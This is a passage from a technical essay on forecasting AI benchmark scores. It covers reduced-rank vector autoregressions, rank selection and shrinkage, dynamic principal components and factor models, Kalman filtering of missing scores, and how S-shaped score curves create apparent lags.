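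| One ahead | 0.450 | 0.540 | 0.360 | 0.180 |
| Two ahead | 0.338 | 0.405 | 0.270 | 0.135 |
| Three ahead | 0.253 | 0.304 | 0.203 | 0.101 |

Science is below its trend, but the model forecasts that it will rise above it, because maths and coding are ahead of their trends and science's own last value has a weight of zero. Extrapolating from science's past alone would probably keep it below trend.

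A multiplier above 1 would make the deviations from trend grow forever. With several factors, $B'A$ is a small matrix, and the forecast deviations shrink to zero only if all its eigenvalues are below 1 in absolute value. Basu, Li and Michailidis (2018) warn in *Low Rank and Structured Modeling of High-dimensional Vector Autoregressions* that an estimated model can fail this condition even when the true process meets it. If the largest eigenvalue is only slightly above 1 in absolute value, they suggest shrinking the eigenvalues below 1 before forecasting. If it is far above 1, that is a reason to re-examine the individual series.

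### Counting parameters

$A$ and $B$ together have $2Nr$ entries, but some of them are redundant. Doubling every entry of $A$ and halving every entry of $B$ leaves all the forecasts unchanged. With $r$ factors there are $r^2$ redundancies of this kind, so the number of free parameters is

$$r(2N - r).$$

For 30 benchmarks and two factors, the reduced-rank coefficient matrix has $2 \times (60 - 2) = 116$ free parameters, compared with 900 in an unrestricted matrix. The difference grows as the model includes more lags (past periods). *Reduced-Rank Matrix Autoregressive Models* (Hecq, Ricardo and Wilms, 2024) gives the example of four economic indicators for each of five countries. An unrestricted VAR for these 20 series needs 400 coefficients with one lag and 1,200 with three.

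The redundancy also limits how we can interpret the factors. Replacing two factors with their sum and their difference, and adjusting the loadings to match, gives exactly the same forecasts. An analyst may find it helpful to label one factor "reasoning" and the other "agentic skill", but the forecasts give no reason to prefer these two factors to their sum and difference, or to any other equivalent pair of mixtures.

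A panel that runs from the first quarter of 2023 to the end of 2026 has 16 quarters and therefore 15 quarterly transitions. In the unrestricted model, the forecast for each benchmark has 30 unknown weights and only 15 transitions to determine them, so infinitely many sets of weights fit the past perfectly. The rank-two model has 116 parameters in total, and the 15 transitions supply 450 values to estimate them, but this comparison makes the estimation look easier than it is because of how the estimation works.

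### From canonical analysis to large panels

These statistical methods predate their use on large panels. T. W. Anderson introduced regression with a low-rank coefficient matrix in 1951. In 1977 Box and Tiao applied a related idea to time series, ranking linear combinations of several series by how predictable they were. For example, the average of maths and coding scores might be easy to predict from past scores, while the gap between them might be almost pure noise.

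*On the detection of contemporaneous relationships* points out a limitation of the Box and Tiao method that went unnoticed for more than 30 years. The method measures how predictable a combination is from the history of all the series, not just from its own past. A combination that looks like noise on its own may still be predictable from the other series, so the method gives only a lower bound on the number of combinations that are unpredictable from their own past. This matters less for a benchmark forecaster, who has the whole panel and wants to use it.

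Velu, Reinsel and Wichern put the low-rank restriction on the VAR itself in 1986. The model above is the one-lag version of theirs. Reinsel had proposed the closely related index model in 1983. The two models are the same with one lag. With more lags, the reduced-rank VAR uses one set of loadings for all lags but lets each lag have its own combinations of past scores, while the index model uses the same combinations for all lags and lets the loadings vary. With only 16 quarters of data, a second lag is hard to justify, so the difference matters little in practice for AI benchmarks.

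Economists have since adapted the method to larger panels. Cubadda and Hecq (2022), in *Dimension Reduction for High Dimensional Vector Autoregressive Models*, find the conditions under which a small VAR generates all the predictable movement in a large system. Besides low rank, the factors' weights and loadings must use the same combinations of series. With a single factor, this means $B$ must be proportional to $A$. For 30 benchmarks and two factors, this second condition cuts the number of parameters from 116 to 60. The three-benchmark example doesn't meet it, because science responds to the factor without contributing to it.

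*Reduced-rank Envelope Vector Autoregressive Models* (Samadi and Herath, 2023) looks for combinations of scores that past values don't predict and whose noise is unrelated to the noise in the predictable combinations. Setting these aside makes the remaining estimates more precise, especially when the irrelevant noise is large. Unlike a rank restriction, this can help even when the coefficient matrix has full rank. But the method still relies on estimated covariances among all the series, so having more benchmarks than quarters remains a problem.

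### Estimating the loadings and weights

The analyst looks for the $A$ and $B$ that would have made past forecast errors as small as possible:

$$\min_{A,B}\ \sum_t\, (y_t - AB'y_{t-1})'\,W\,(y_t - AB'y_{t-1}).$$

The matrix $W$ gives less weight to errors on noisy benchmarks. It also accounts for correlated errors, which may arise because the same release affects scores on two coding tests. If the errors are normally distributed and $W$ is the inverse of their covariance matrix, the solution is the maximum-likelihood estimate, under which the observed data are most probable.

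Anderson (2002) notes in *Canonical correlation analysis and reduced rank regression in autoregressive models* that, without a limit on the rank, this estimate is the same as ordinary least squares. The analyst can then fit each benchmark's equation separately. A limit on the rank makes the equations share a few combinations of past scores, so the analyst has to fit them together, but can still calculate the solution exactly, without trial and error. Write $S_{yy}$ for the covariance matrix of current values, $S_{xx}$ for that of the previous quarter's values and $S_{yx}$ for the covariances between current and previous values. Samadi and Herath's form of the calculation has four steps.

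1. Rescale the covariances to obtain $C = S_{yy}^{-1/2}\,S_{yx}\,S_{xx}^{-1/2}$. This removes differences in variance between benchmarks and the correlations within each quarter.
2. Apply a singular value decomposition to $C$. It produces pairs of combinations, one of current scores and one of past scores, and the singular value of each pair is the correlation between them. Statisticians call these values canonical correlations. The largest is the highest correlation that any such pair can reach.
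3. Keep the $r$ largest singular values and set the others to zero, which gives $C_r$.
4. Undo the rescaling: $AB' = S_{yy}^{1/2}\,C_r\,S_{xx}^{-1/2}$.

If the analyst keeps all the singular values in step 3, step 4 gives ordinary least squares. The rank restriction therefore only removes the weakest links between past and present.

For example, suppose two benchmarks each have a variance of one and are uncorrelated within a quarter, so the rescaling changes nothing. The least-squares forecast for each is 0.5 times its own last value plus 0.3 times the other's. The singular values are 0.8, for the sum of the two benchmarks, and 0.2, for their difference. If the last values were 1 and 0, the unrestricted forecasts would be 0.5 and 0.3. The rank-one model deletes the difference, so both forecasts become 0.4 and it loses some weak evidence that the leading benchmark will stay ahead.

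An iterative method is more convenient when the analyst wants further restrictions, such as giving science no weight in the factor. *Reduced Rank Regression Models in Economics and Finance* (Cubadda and Hecq, 2021) describes a switching algorithm that starts from a guess at $B$ and estimates $A$ by regression. It then holds $A$ fixed, estimates $B$, and repeats until the estimates settle.

### Choosing the rank

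A likelihood-ratio test asks whether the canonical correlations beyond the first $r$ could all be zero. With $\rho_i$ for the $i$th correlation and $T$ for the number of transitions, the statistic is

$$LR(r) = -T\sum_{i>r}\ln(1-\rho_i^2).$$

If the true rank is $r$, the test statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with $(N-r)^2$ degrees of freedom in a long sample. In the two-benchmark example, the deleted correlation of 0.2 adds $-\ln(0.96) = 0.041$ to the statistic per transition. After 15 transitions the statistic is only 0.6, far below the 5% critical value of 3.84. The same correlation would become significant only after 95 transitions, or almost 24 years of quarterly data, so a weak second factor could easily be real and remain undetectable for decades.

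With more benchmarks, the test errs in the opposite direction and finds factors that don't exist. In six series of independent, normally distributed noise with 15 transitions, there is nothing to predict. But with six weights to choose for past scores and six for current scores, it is easy to find combinations that correlate by chance, and the largest canonical correlation is typically above 0.9. The statistic for the hypothesis of no factors averages about 70, while the critical value is 51, so the test would usually reject that hypothesis. A standard small-sample correction replaces the 15 in the formula with 8.5 and lowers the average to about 39, close to the theoretical value of 36.

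Volatility that changes over time also causes false positives. Cubadda and Hecq's survey describes simulations in which large errors came in clusters, as they do in financial markets. The usual critical values were too low in these simulations, and larger samples made the problem worse. AI records also come in bursts, so an uncorrected test on a benchmark panel would probably overestimate the number of factors.

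Information criteria replace the test with a penalty for each parameter. The analyst subtracts the total penalty from twice the log-likelihood and picks the rank with the highest result. The penalty per parameter is 2 in Akaike's criterion and $\ln T$ in Schwarz's, which is 2.7 for 15 transitions. In the two-benchmark example, Akaike's criterion would select the second factor after 49 transitions and Schwarz's after 117. Cubadda (2025), in *VAR models with an index structure*, cites several studies in which such criteria chose the rank better than likelihood-ratio tests. In a very short sample of six pure-noise series, however, a chance correlation above 0.9 would often make even Schwarz's criterion select one factor.

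*High dimensional VAR with low rank transition* (2019) uses a related rule that adds a penalty to the forecast error, roughly in proportion to the square root of the rank. It proves that the rank chosen this way predicts almost as well as the best fixed rank, which nobody knows in advance. But the penalty formula also contains unknown quantities, and the constants in such formulas are usually too large, so the paper recommends setting the size of the penalty from the data.

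The most direct way to choose the rank is to compare forecast errors. Barratt and colleagues describe walk-forward validation, in which every test observation comes after the data used to fit the model. An analyst might fit ranks zero to three on the first eight transitions, forecast the next quarter, add that quarter to the data and repeat. Fifteen transitions allow seven forecasts. Thirty benchmarks would give 210 errors for each rank, but from only seven quarters, so one quarter with an exceptional release could decide which rank has the lowest error. Including rank zero is important because comparing it with the other ranks shows whether the panel helps predict anything beyond the trends.

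### More benchmarks than quarters

The classical method cannot be used with 30 benchmarks and 15 transitions. The past scores then vary in at most 15 independent directions, so their covariance matrix $S_{xx}$ has no inverse, which the first step of the calculation requires.

Skipping the inverse wouldn't help. With 30 adjustable weights, some combination of past scores can match any list of 15 numbers exactly, even 15 rolls of a die. The canonical correlations therefore equal 1 whether or not the past predicts anything, and the likelihood-ratio test requires the logarithm of zero. Limiting the rank doesn't prevent this, because even a rank-one model uses one combination of past scores, and one is enough for a perfect match. Having 450 observed values for 116 parameters was therefore misleadingly reassuring.

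Panels of this shape need some form of shrinkage, which pulls estimates towards zero or another simple value. Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squared size of the coefficients. In the notation used here, the estimate that Barratt and colleagues give becomes

$$\hat\Pi = S_{yx}\,(S_{xx} + \lambda I)^{-1},$$

where $\hat\Pi$ is the estimated coefficient matrix, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Adding $\lambda$ to the diagonal of $S_{xx}$ guarantees that the inverse exists. If past scores had variance $s^2$ in some direction, ridge multiplies the least-squares coefficient in that direction by $s^2/(s^2+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a direction with a variance of 2 keeps 95% of its coefficient and one with a variance of 0.05 keeps a third. A direction in which past scores never varied gets a coefficient of zero.

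Ridge doesn't produce a low rank by itself, but the analyst can apply a singular value decomposition to $\hat\Pi$ afterwards and keep the largest terms. A nuclear-norm penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the singular values, shrinks the estimate and lowers its rank in one step. In the two-benchmark example, a penalty that subtracts 0.3 from each singular value, stopping at zero, turns 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.5 and 0. Last values of 1 and 0 then give forecasts of 0.25 for both benchmarks instead of 0.4.

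*Change point detection in low-rank VAR processes* (2023) penalizes the singular values of the fitted forecasts, instead of those of the coefficient matrix, when there are fewer time points than series. This makes sense because a short panel contains some information about the forecasts but none about coefficients in directions where past scores did not vary.

Bayesian methods express the same preference for small coefficients through a prior, a probability distribution over the coefficients' values chosen before seeing the data. Cubadda and Hecq's survey describes a method by Carriero and colleagues that first estimates a large VAR with a prior common in economics, then applies a singular value decomposition to the average estimate and keeps the first $r$ terms. In simulations that Cubadda reports, Bayesian estimation of the index model outperformed the classical version with as few as 15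 or 20 series. A ridge penalty also improved an extended index model with 20 series.

Shrinkage always gives an estimate, but the estimate can depend more on the penalty than on the data. Suppose the maths and coding records had always moved by the same amount. Past data could not show which of them predicts later changes, and ridge would give each half the weight. The factor weights of 0.5 and 0.5 in the three-benchmark example would therefore be the same whether both benchmarks mattered or only one did and the data could not show which.

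Basu and colleagues show theoretically that reliable estimation needs a number of time points roughly proportional to the number of series, and more when the series depend strongly on one another. The result doesn't give an exact minimum, but reliable estimation is clearly difficult when a panel has half as many transitions as benchmarks.

One recent economic panel has nearly this shape. *Bayesian precision factor models for high-dimensional macroeconomic time series* (Dunson, 2026) fits a VAR to 100 US series with 100 quarters of training data, using a prior that pushes most coefficients close to zero and leaves a few large. The VAR's mean squared error on 20 later quarters was 0.563, where 1 is the variance of each series in the training period. A competing factor model with changing volatility had an error of 218.8. Dunson doesn't trace that failure to a single cause, but the result shows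 how badly a sophisticated model can forecast when there are as many series as quarters. The panel also includes only series with no gaps. For AI benchmarks, that rule would exclude every test introduced after the panel began, such as FrontierMath, which appeared in late 2024.

An analyst could avoid the worst of these problems by choosing perhaps six benchmarks with full histories. A rank-one model would then have 11 parameters, a rank-two model 20 and an unrestricted VAR 36. The classical method would produce an estimate, but given the results for pure noise, it would deserve little confidence without shrinkage or a corrected test. With only six benchmarks, the analyst would also lose much of the method's appeal, which is using many series to help forecast each one.

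### What the model predicts

At rank one, the forecast deviations from trend always stay in the same proportions. In the three-benchmark example, the ratio is 3 to 2 to 1, whatever the last values were and however far ahead the forecast is. If the factor had been −0.2 instead of 0.6, all three forecasts would have been below trend, at −0.18, −0.12 and −0.06. The model would be wrong if maths regularly stayed above its trend while coding fell predictably below its own.

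Fixed proportions also make some combinations of benchmarks unpredictable. For example, the forecast for maths minus 1.5 times coding is $0.54 - 1.5 \times 0.36 = 0$ in every quarter. An analyst can test this by trying to predict that combination from past scores. A model with $N$ benchmarks and $r$ factors implies $N - r$ independent combinations of this kind, so a rank-two model of 30 benchmarks implies 28.

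The proportions also provide a check on the one-factor view. If a single general capability drives all scores, each benchmark's loading should be proportional to its slope in Epoch AI's equation. A second factor allows these proportions to change over time, and allows coding scores to fall back towards their trend quickly while maths scores stay high for a year. It is worth adding only if such differences recur often enough to improve forecasts.

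The model also allows some benchmarks to lead and others only to follow. In the example, maths and coding contribute to the factor, while science only responds to it. Hecq and colleagues separate combinations that can't be predicted from combinations that don't help to predict anything else. Last quarter's gap between maths and coding is of the second kind, because values of 0.8 and 0.4 give the same forecasts as 0.6 and 0.6. *On the reduced-rank model with leading index* (Hu, 2011) combines the reduced-rank and index models to extract a leading index directly. Cubadda and Hecq's stricter conditions for a small VAR, however, rule out pure followers in a one-factor model, because every benchmark that responds to the factor must also contribute to it.

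One benchmark can easily appear to lead another just because evaluators run it sooner. If they usually run a maths test within days of a release and a science test three months later, maths scores will predict science scores even if models improve at both simultaneously. Even a real lead need not be causal. Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, stress that one series can improve forecasts of another without any guarantee that intervening on the first would change the second accordingly. For example, training a model specifically for the maths test might not improve its science score.

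Finally, the model assumes that past data do not predict the part of the scores that the factors leave unexplained. If science scores come in below forecast this quarter, the model gives no reason to expect another shortfall next quarter. This is stricter than a typical factor model, which allows the part specific to each series to persist in its own way. The assumption is easy to test by checking whether a benchmark's forecast errors are correlated from one quarter to the next.

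Benchmarks might well fail this test. A new training method could raise science scores for several quarters without affecting anything else, and the three-benchmark model would underestimate science each time. Cubadda describes an extension, the index-augmented autoregression, that also lets each series depend on its own past. For 30 benchmarks and two factors, it adds 30 parameters, for a total of 146. Basu and colleagues go further and add a sparse (mostly zero) matrix, which can also include direct links between particular pairs of series. They can separate the sparse part from the low-rank part only if the low-rank part spreads over many series. A factor that moved only one or two benchmarks would be almost impossible to distinguish from a benchmark-specific effect.

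## Dynamic principal components and dynamic factor models

A reduced-rank VAR finds the combinations of past scores that best predict the next quarter's scores. With principal components and factor models, the analyst first finds a few series that reproduce the whole panel as well as possible, and then forecasts those series. The dynamic versions also allow a benchmark to respond to a factor after a delay, which matters for AI because scores on hard benchmarks often start to rise long after scores on easy ones.

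### Ordinary principal components

The first principal component of a panel is the series $f_t$ that reproduces all the benchmarks with the smallest total squared error when each benchmark has one fixed loading:

$$\min_{\lambda,\,f}\ \sum_t\sum_i\,(y_{it}-\lambda_i f_t)^2.$$

The loadings are given by the eigenvector of the scores' covariance matrix with the largest eigenvalue, and the component is the sum of the scores weighted by those loadings. Suppose maths and coding scores each have a variance of one, and their correlation is 0.8. The eigenvalues are then 1.8 and 0.2. The first component is proportional to the sum of the two scores and reproduces 90% of the variation, while the second is proportional to their difference and reproduces the other 10%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* mentions earlier research that used a handful of such components to describe language models' capabilities.

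Principal components differ slightly from factors. *One Capability or Many* (2026), a study of AI benchmarks, prefers factor analysis because components mix shared variation with variation unique to one test. Barigozzi and Hallin (2023), in *Dynamic Factor Models*, add that almost any data have principal components, whereas a factor model makes assumptions that the data can violate. The difference shrinks as the number of benchmarks grows. If 30 benchmarks have uncorrelated specific parts, each with a variance of 0.5, the specific part of their average has a variance of only about 0.017.

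Economists usually forecast with ordinary principal components by projecting each component forward, multiplying by the loadings, and adding a separate forecast of the part of each series that the components don't explain.

### A factor that arrives late

Ordinary principal components are computed only from covariances between scores in the same quarter. Suppose the maths score equals $f_t$ and the science score equals $f_{t-1}$, where $f$ is unpredictable noise with a variance of one. A single factor drives both benchmarks, but their scores in any given quarter depend on different draws of $f$, so their correlation is zero and both eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are 1. The analysis therefore gives two components, each explaining half of the variance, instead of one that explains all of it.

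One dynamic component is enough here. It is simply the maths score, because the analyst can reconstruct science from last quarter's maths. A rank-one VAR also works:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\hat y_{\text{maths},\,t+1}\\ \hat y_{\text{science},\,t+1}\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}y_{\text{maths},\,t}\\ y_{\text{science},\,t}\end{pmatrix}.$$

One quarter ahead, it forecasts science perfectly but can only forecast the average for maths. Two quarters ahead, it forecasts each score at its own average, because nobody has yet seen the draws of $f$ that will determine them.

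An analyst who keeps only one ordinary component may lose all of this. Because the eigenvalues are equal, sampling noise decides which component comes first. If that component is the sum of the two scores, it predicts half the variance of next quarter's science score, but if it is the science score alone, it predicts nothing.

More generally, if $q$ unpredictable shocks affect the panel for up to $s$ quarters after the quarter in which they occur, an ordinary factor model needs as many as $q(s+1)$ factors to describe them. A single improvement that affected different tests at different times over four quarters could therefore look like four separate capabilities.

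### Two-sided components

David Brillinger introduced dynamic principal components in 1964. As Peña and Yohai (2025), in *Forecasting High Dimensional Time Series with Dynamic Dimension Reduction*, explain, he used combinations of past, present and future values that reconstruct the observed series as well as possible. He calculated them in the frequency domain, which means splitting every series into cycles of different lengths. For each length there is a matrix much like a covariance matrix, except that it also contains information about which series leads and by how much. In the maths and science example, the matrix at frequency $\theta$ is, apart from a constant,

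$$\begin{pmatrix}1&e^{i\theta}\\ e^{-i\theta}&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are 2 and 0 at every frequency, so one component accounts for everything.

Converted back to calendar time, that component is

$$\frac{y_{\text{maths},\,t}+y_{\text{science},\,t+1}}{\sqrt2}=\sqrt2\,f_t,$$

which uses next quarter's science score. This is sensible for describing the past. If both tests were noisy, each would give its own reading of $f_t$, and averaging two equally noisy readings would halve the error variance. In the latest quarter, however, the second reading doesn't exist yet. The analyst could shift the component back by a quarter, so that it combines last quarter's maths score with this quarter's science score. But then it measures $f_{t-1}$, and the forecast for science needs $f_t$.

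Longer filters lose more quarters at each end of the sample. If a component uses two quarters on either side, a panel of 16 quarters gives complete values for only 12. Two of the four missing quarters are the most recent ones, where any forecast has to start. Barigozzi and Hallin conclude that two-sided filters perform poorly at the ends of the sample and are unsuitable for prediction.

### The generalized dynamic factor model

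Mario Forni, Marc Hallin, Marco Lippi and Lucrezia Reichlin built a general factor model on Brillinger's idea in 2000. For each series it reads

$$y_{it}=b_{i0}'u_t+b_{i1}'u_{t-1}+b_{i2}'u_{t-2}+\dots+\xi_{it},$$

where $u_t$ holds $q$ unpredictable shocks that affect the whole panel and $\xi_{it}$ is the benchmark-specific part. The coefficients $b$ give every benchmark its own pattern of response. For example, a new training method might raise a maths test at once and an agentic coding test half a year later.

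The model allows weak correlations between the benchmark-specific parts, so two similar coding tests can move together for reasons other than a common factor. The theory separates these local correlations from common factors by assuming that the number of series grows without limit. The eigenvalues that belong to the common shocks then also grow without limit, while the others stay bounded. This distinction is less useful with 30 benchmarks. If eight of them are coding tests, it doesn't determine whether coding is a third factor or a local correlation.

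Forni and his co-authors first estimated the model with two-sided components, which use future values, so their estimates had the same problem at the end of the sample. Their 2005 version assumes that responses last a limited number of periods. It uses dynamic components only to estimate how much of the covariance between series is shared, then extracts ordinary components from that shared part without using future values. A later version replaces the two-sided filters with an autoregression.

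Gersing (2024), in *On the Existence of One-Sided Representations for the Generalised Dynamic Factor Model*, proves that the future values were never essential. Under fairly mild conditions, current and past data are enough to write down the common part. One of Gersing's examples has two kinds of series that respond to the same shock $\varepsilon_t$:

$$y_{1t}=\varepsilon_t-3\varepsilon_{t-1},\qquad y_{2t}=\varepsilon_t-2\varepsilon_{t-1}.$$

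The latest shock equals $3y_{2t}-2y_{1t}$, although neither series' own history is enough to recover it. A second series can therefore replace the future values that a single series would need. The proof that a one-sided form exists assumes infinitely many series with an infinite past, so it does not establish that the form can be estimated from four years of benchmark scores.

### One-sided components

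Peña, Smucler and Yohai (2017), in *Forecasting Multiple Time Series with One-Sided Dynamic Principal Components*, take a more direct route and rule out future values from the start. Their component is a weighted sum of current scores and up to $k_1$ lags of them:

$$f_t=\sum_{i}\sum_{h=0}^{k_1}a_{hi}\,y_{i,t-h}.$$

The component and up to $k_2$ of its own lags then reconstruct each series:

$$\hat y_{it}=\alpha_i+\sum_{h=0}^{k_2}b_{hi}\,f_{t-h}.$$

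The analyst chooses all the weights to minimise the average squared reconstruction error. The algorithm starts from the first ordinary component and finds the best $\alpha$ and $b$ by regression. It then holds those fixed, finds the best $a$, and repeats until the error stops falling, though it can stop at a local minimum. A second component reconstructs the first one's residuals. To forecast the original series, the analyst forecasts each component with an ordinary single-series model and puts the results into the second formula.

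Peña and colleagues tested the method on simulated panels of 50 to 200 series. In one set, a single dynamic factor was equivalent to four ordinary ones. The common and specific parts each had an average variance of about one, so a perfect forecast of the common part would have a mean squared error near 1, and forecasting the average would have an error near 2. With 50 series and 50 periods, the one-sided component had an error of 1.46, compared with 1.54 for ordinary components. With 200 series and 200 periods, the errors were 1.23 and 1.36. When the factor was highly persistent, however, the two methods were about equally good, because the factor's current value already contained most of the information in its lags. All the methods were given the true number of factors and lags, which a benchmark forecaster would not know.

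Results on real data were mixed. With 94 monthly US economic series, one-sided components cut the two-year forecast error for jobless claims by 29% compared with a single-series model, while ordinary components raised it by at least 9%. Ordinary components did better for the real money supply.

A benchmark panel is much shorter than any of these. With 30 benchmarks and one lag in each formula, the component has 60 weights but only 15 quarterly values. As with the reduced-rank VAR, the weights can fit the data by chance, so the estimates need shrinkage.

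Peña and Yohai's more recent method, "core components", chooses the weights to minimise the forecast error at a given horizon rather than the error in reconstructing the present, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. Without lags or a penalty, and with a horizon of one quarter, a single core component gives a forecast of the form $\gamma\beta'y_t$, which is a rank-one VAR.

### Missing scores and new benchmarks

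None of these component methods copes easily with a ragged table. Dynamic factor models can, once the analyst writes them in state-space form, with one equation for the scores and one for the factors:

$$y_t=\Lambda f_t+e_t,\qquad f_t=\Phi f_{t-1}+u_t.$$

Here $\Lambda$ holds the loadings, $\Phi$ describes how the factors carry over from one quarter to the next, and $e_t$ contains the specific parts. The Kalman filter, a standard recursive formula, predicts the factors from last quarter's estimate and corrects the prediction using whatever scores have arrived.

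For example, a single factor might keep 0.8 of its value each quarter and have new shocks with a variance of 0.24. If last quarter's estimate was 0.5, with an error variance of 0.25, the prediction for this quarter is $0.8\times0.5=0.4$, with a variance of $0.64\times0.25+0.24=0.40$. A maths score of 1.0, in logits above trend, then arrives. Its loading is 1 and its noise variance is 0.40, the same as the prediction's variance, so the filter weights the score and the prediction equally. This moves the estimate to 0.7 and reduces its error variance to 0.20. A coding score of 0.5 with a noise variance of 0.20 then moves the estimate to 0.6.

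| Scores available | Estimated factor | Error variance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Maths and coding | 0.60 | 0.10 |

If nobody runs the coding test, the filter skips that step, and the estimate stays at 0.7 with a larger error variance. The model estimates the missing score as the coding test's loading times the factor. Mosley, Chan and Gibberd (2023) update on one score at a time in *sparseDFM* because this is much faster than updating on all scores together. This method requires the specific parts to be unrelated to one another.

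In practice, the loadings are also unknown. Banbura and Modugno (2014), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Factor Models on Datasets with Arbitrary Pattern*, estimate them with an algorithm that alternates between two steps. The first step uses the current loadings and a smoother (a version of the filter that also uses later data) to estimate the factors in every quarter. The second step re-estimates the loadings from those factors and the available scores. The steps repeat until the fit stops improving. The analyst can keep a benchmark introduced in late 2024 by leaving its earlier cells blank, without shortening the panel.

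But a blank cell adds no information, so a loading estimated from only three scores on a new benchmark would be little better than a guess. *Maximum a Posteriori Estimation of Dynamic Factor Models with Incomplete Data* (2022) combines the same algorithm with the Bayesian approach used for large VARs. A prior of that kind could pull a new benchmark's loading towards the average loading of similar benchmarks.

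The method also assumes that, given the observed scores, whether a score is missing does not depend on its value. AI developers can choose which scores to publish, and if they tend to leave out disappointing ones, the estimates of the missing scores will be too high. In the frontier layout, the analyst has to leave cells blank for quarters without a test, or the filter will treat the old record as a new score.

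### From factors to the rank of a VAR

The state-space form also shows when a factor model and a reduced-rank VAR agree. If the factors and specific parts are unrelated, the scores have covariance matrix $V=\Lambda\Gamma\Lambda'+\Psi$, where $\Gamma$ is the covariance matrix of the $r$ factors and $\Psi$ is that of the specific parts. The coefficient matrix of the best linear forecast from one lag is the covariance between successive quarters' scores multiplied by $V^{-1}$.

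If the specific parts are unpredictable noise, only the factors connect one quarter to the next. The covariance between successive quarters is $\Lambda\Phi\Gamma\Lambda'$, and the coefficient matrix is

$$\Pi=\Lambda\Phi\Gamma\Lambda'V^{-1}.$$

$\Lambda$ has only $r$ columns, so $\Pi$ has rank at most $r$. The rank may be lower, because a factor with no persistence contributes to this quarter's correlations but not to the forecast. A longer history improves the estimates of the factors, but the forecasts still depend on only $r$ numbers. Cubadda and Hecq connect the two kinds of model under the similar condition that past data can't predict the remainder.

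Now suppose each specific part persists, with $e_t=De_{t-1}+v_t$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix and $v_t$ is noise. The coefficient matrix becomes

$$\Pi=D+(\Lambda\Phi-D\Lambda)\,\Gamma\Lambda'V^{-1}.$$

The second term still has rank at most $r$. But $D$ gives every benchmark a weight on its own last value, so $\Pi$ generally has full rank, even with a single factor.

To illustrate the effect, suppose two benchmarks each have a loading of 1 on the factor. The factor and both specific parts each have a variance of 1, and the factor keeps 0.8 of its value each quarter.

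| Persistence of specific parts | Weight on own last score | Weight on the other score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 | 2 |

In the last row, the other benchmark does not improve the forecast, even though a common factor causes half of each score's variance. The factor and the specific part fade at the same rate, so a forecaster doesn't need to know which of them put a score above its trend. A real shared factor therefore makes the panel useful for forecasting only if it behaves differently over time from the specific parts.

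This case may be close to the truth for AI. Models rarely lose general capability from one generation to the next, and an advantage in coding may last just as long. Barigozzi and Hallin argue that a realistic factor model for series that wander without returning to a fixed level must usually let the parts specific to each series wander too. If the shared factors and the specific parts are all random walks, the best forecast of every score is its own last value plus its usual growth. If the scores also contain measurement noise, the other benchmarks become useful again, because they help show how much of a surprising result was noise and so won't persist.

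Economic series often have persistent specific parts. *Dynamic factor models with jagged edge panel data* (Pinheiro, Rua and Dias, 2009) found clear signs of this in a large fraction of 132 monthly US series, even after removing seven factors. In their simulations, modelling the persistence substantially improved estimates of both the missing values and the factors at the end of the sample. The usual method adds every specific part to the hidden series that the Kalman filter tracks, so a model with two factors and 30 benchmarks has to track 32 hidden series.

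### How S-curves create lags and extra factors

A hard test can seem to lag an easy one even if both respond immediately to the same capability, because on an S-curve the harder test starts to rise later. For example, an easy test might have a difficulty of 2.0 and a hard one 3.1 on the scale of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, both with a slope of 4. If capability rises by 0.55 a year, the hard test reaches any given score two years after the easy one.

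| Year | Capability | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.45 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 2.00 | 50% | 1% |
| 2 | 2.55 | 90% | 10% |
| 3 | 3.10 | 99% | 50% |
| 4 | 3.65 | 99.9% | 90% |

The hard test follows exactly the same path as the easy test, two years later. Across the five dates, the correlation between the two scores is only 0.71, so ordinary principal components of the standardised scores would assign 15% of the variation to a second component. The yearly gains have a correlation of −0.98, because the easy test gains most in the first two years and the hard test in the last two. An analyst could easily mistake this for a trade-off between two skills.

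A VAR in percentages with enough lags could capture the easy test's lead over the hard one, which would help with forecasts while progress kept the same pace. But the delay is the gap in difficulty divided by the speed of progress, here $1.1/0.55=2$ years. If the speed doubled, the delay would shrink to one year, and a model with a fixed two-year lag would predict the hard test's rise too late.

The logit transform removes this problem when the curves have the assumed shape. Both tests then gain 2.2 logits every year, so neither lags the other and one factor describes both.

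*The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which estimates a single capability number for each AI model, moves scores of exactly 0 or 1 inward by 0.001 before taking logits. A benchmark on which models solve nothing therefore stays at −6.9 logits, however far the models are from solving their first problem. The series starts to rise only when capability is high enough, so the lag returns. Scores near a guessing floor behave the same way unless the analyst first subtracts the effect of guessing.

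Logit scores are also noisier near 0% and 100%. On a test with 100 independent questions, the standard error of the logit is about 0.2 at a score of 50% and about 1.0 at 99%. A Kalman filter with one fixed noise variance per benchmark would give far too much weight to a nearly saturated test. Letting the variance depend on the predicted score would fix most of this problem.

The logit also can't straighten a score curve whose shape isn't logistic. Suppose half the problems on a test have a difficulty of 2.0, the other half have a difficulty of 4.2, and the slope is 4 for both. As capability rises from 2.55 to 3.65 over two years, the score rises only from 45% to 55%, because models already solve most of the easy half and still fail most of the hard half. That is a gain of 0.4 logits, while a test whose problems all have a difficulty of 3.1 gains 4.4. A linear factor model would treat the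 plateau as a benchmark-specific slowdown, or as a new factor if several tests had the same mixture. The analyst could avoid this by grouping problems by difficulty and giving each group its own series, if evaluators publish results for individual problems.

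## The view that benchmarks move for reasons of their own

Reduced-rank VARs and dynamic factor models treat the benchmark-specific part of a score as a remainder. On the third view, that remainder is large and often lasting, because developers improve particular skills by working on them directly. A forecaster who agrees would spend less time estimating shared factors and more time finding out what developers are training their models to do.

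### What remains after general capability

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes an ordinary principal component analysis of the data behind the ECI, which then covered 39 benchmarks. Epoch AI kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. It filled in each missing score on the logit scale, using the five models with the most similar results.

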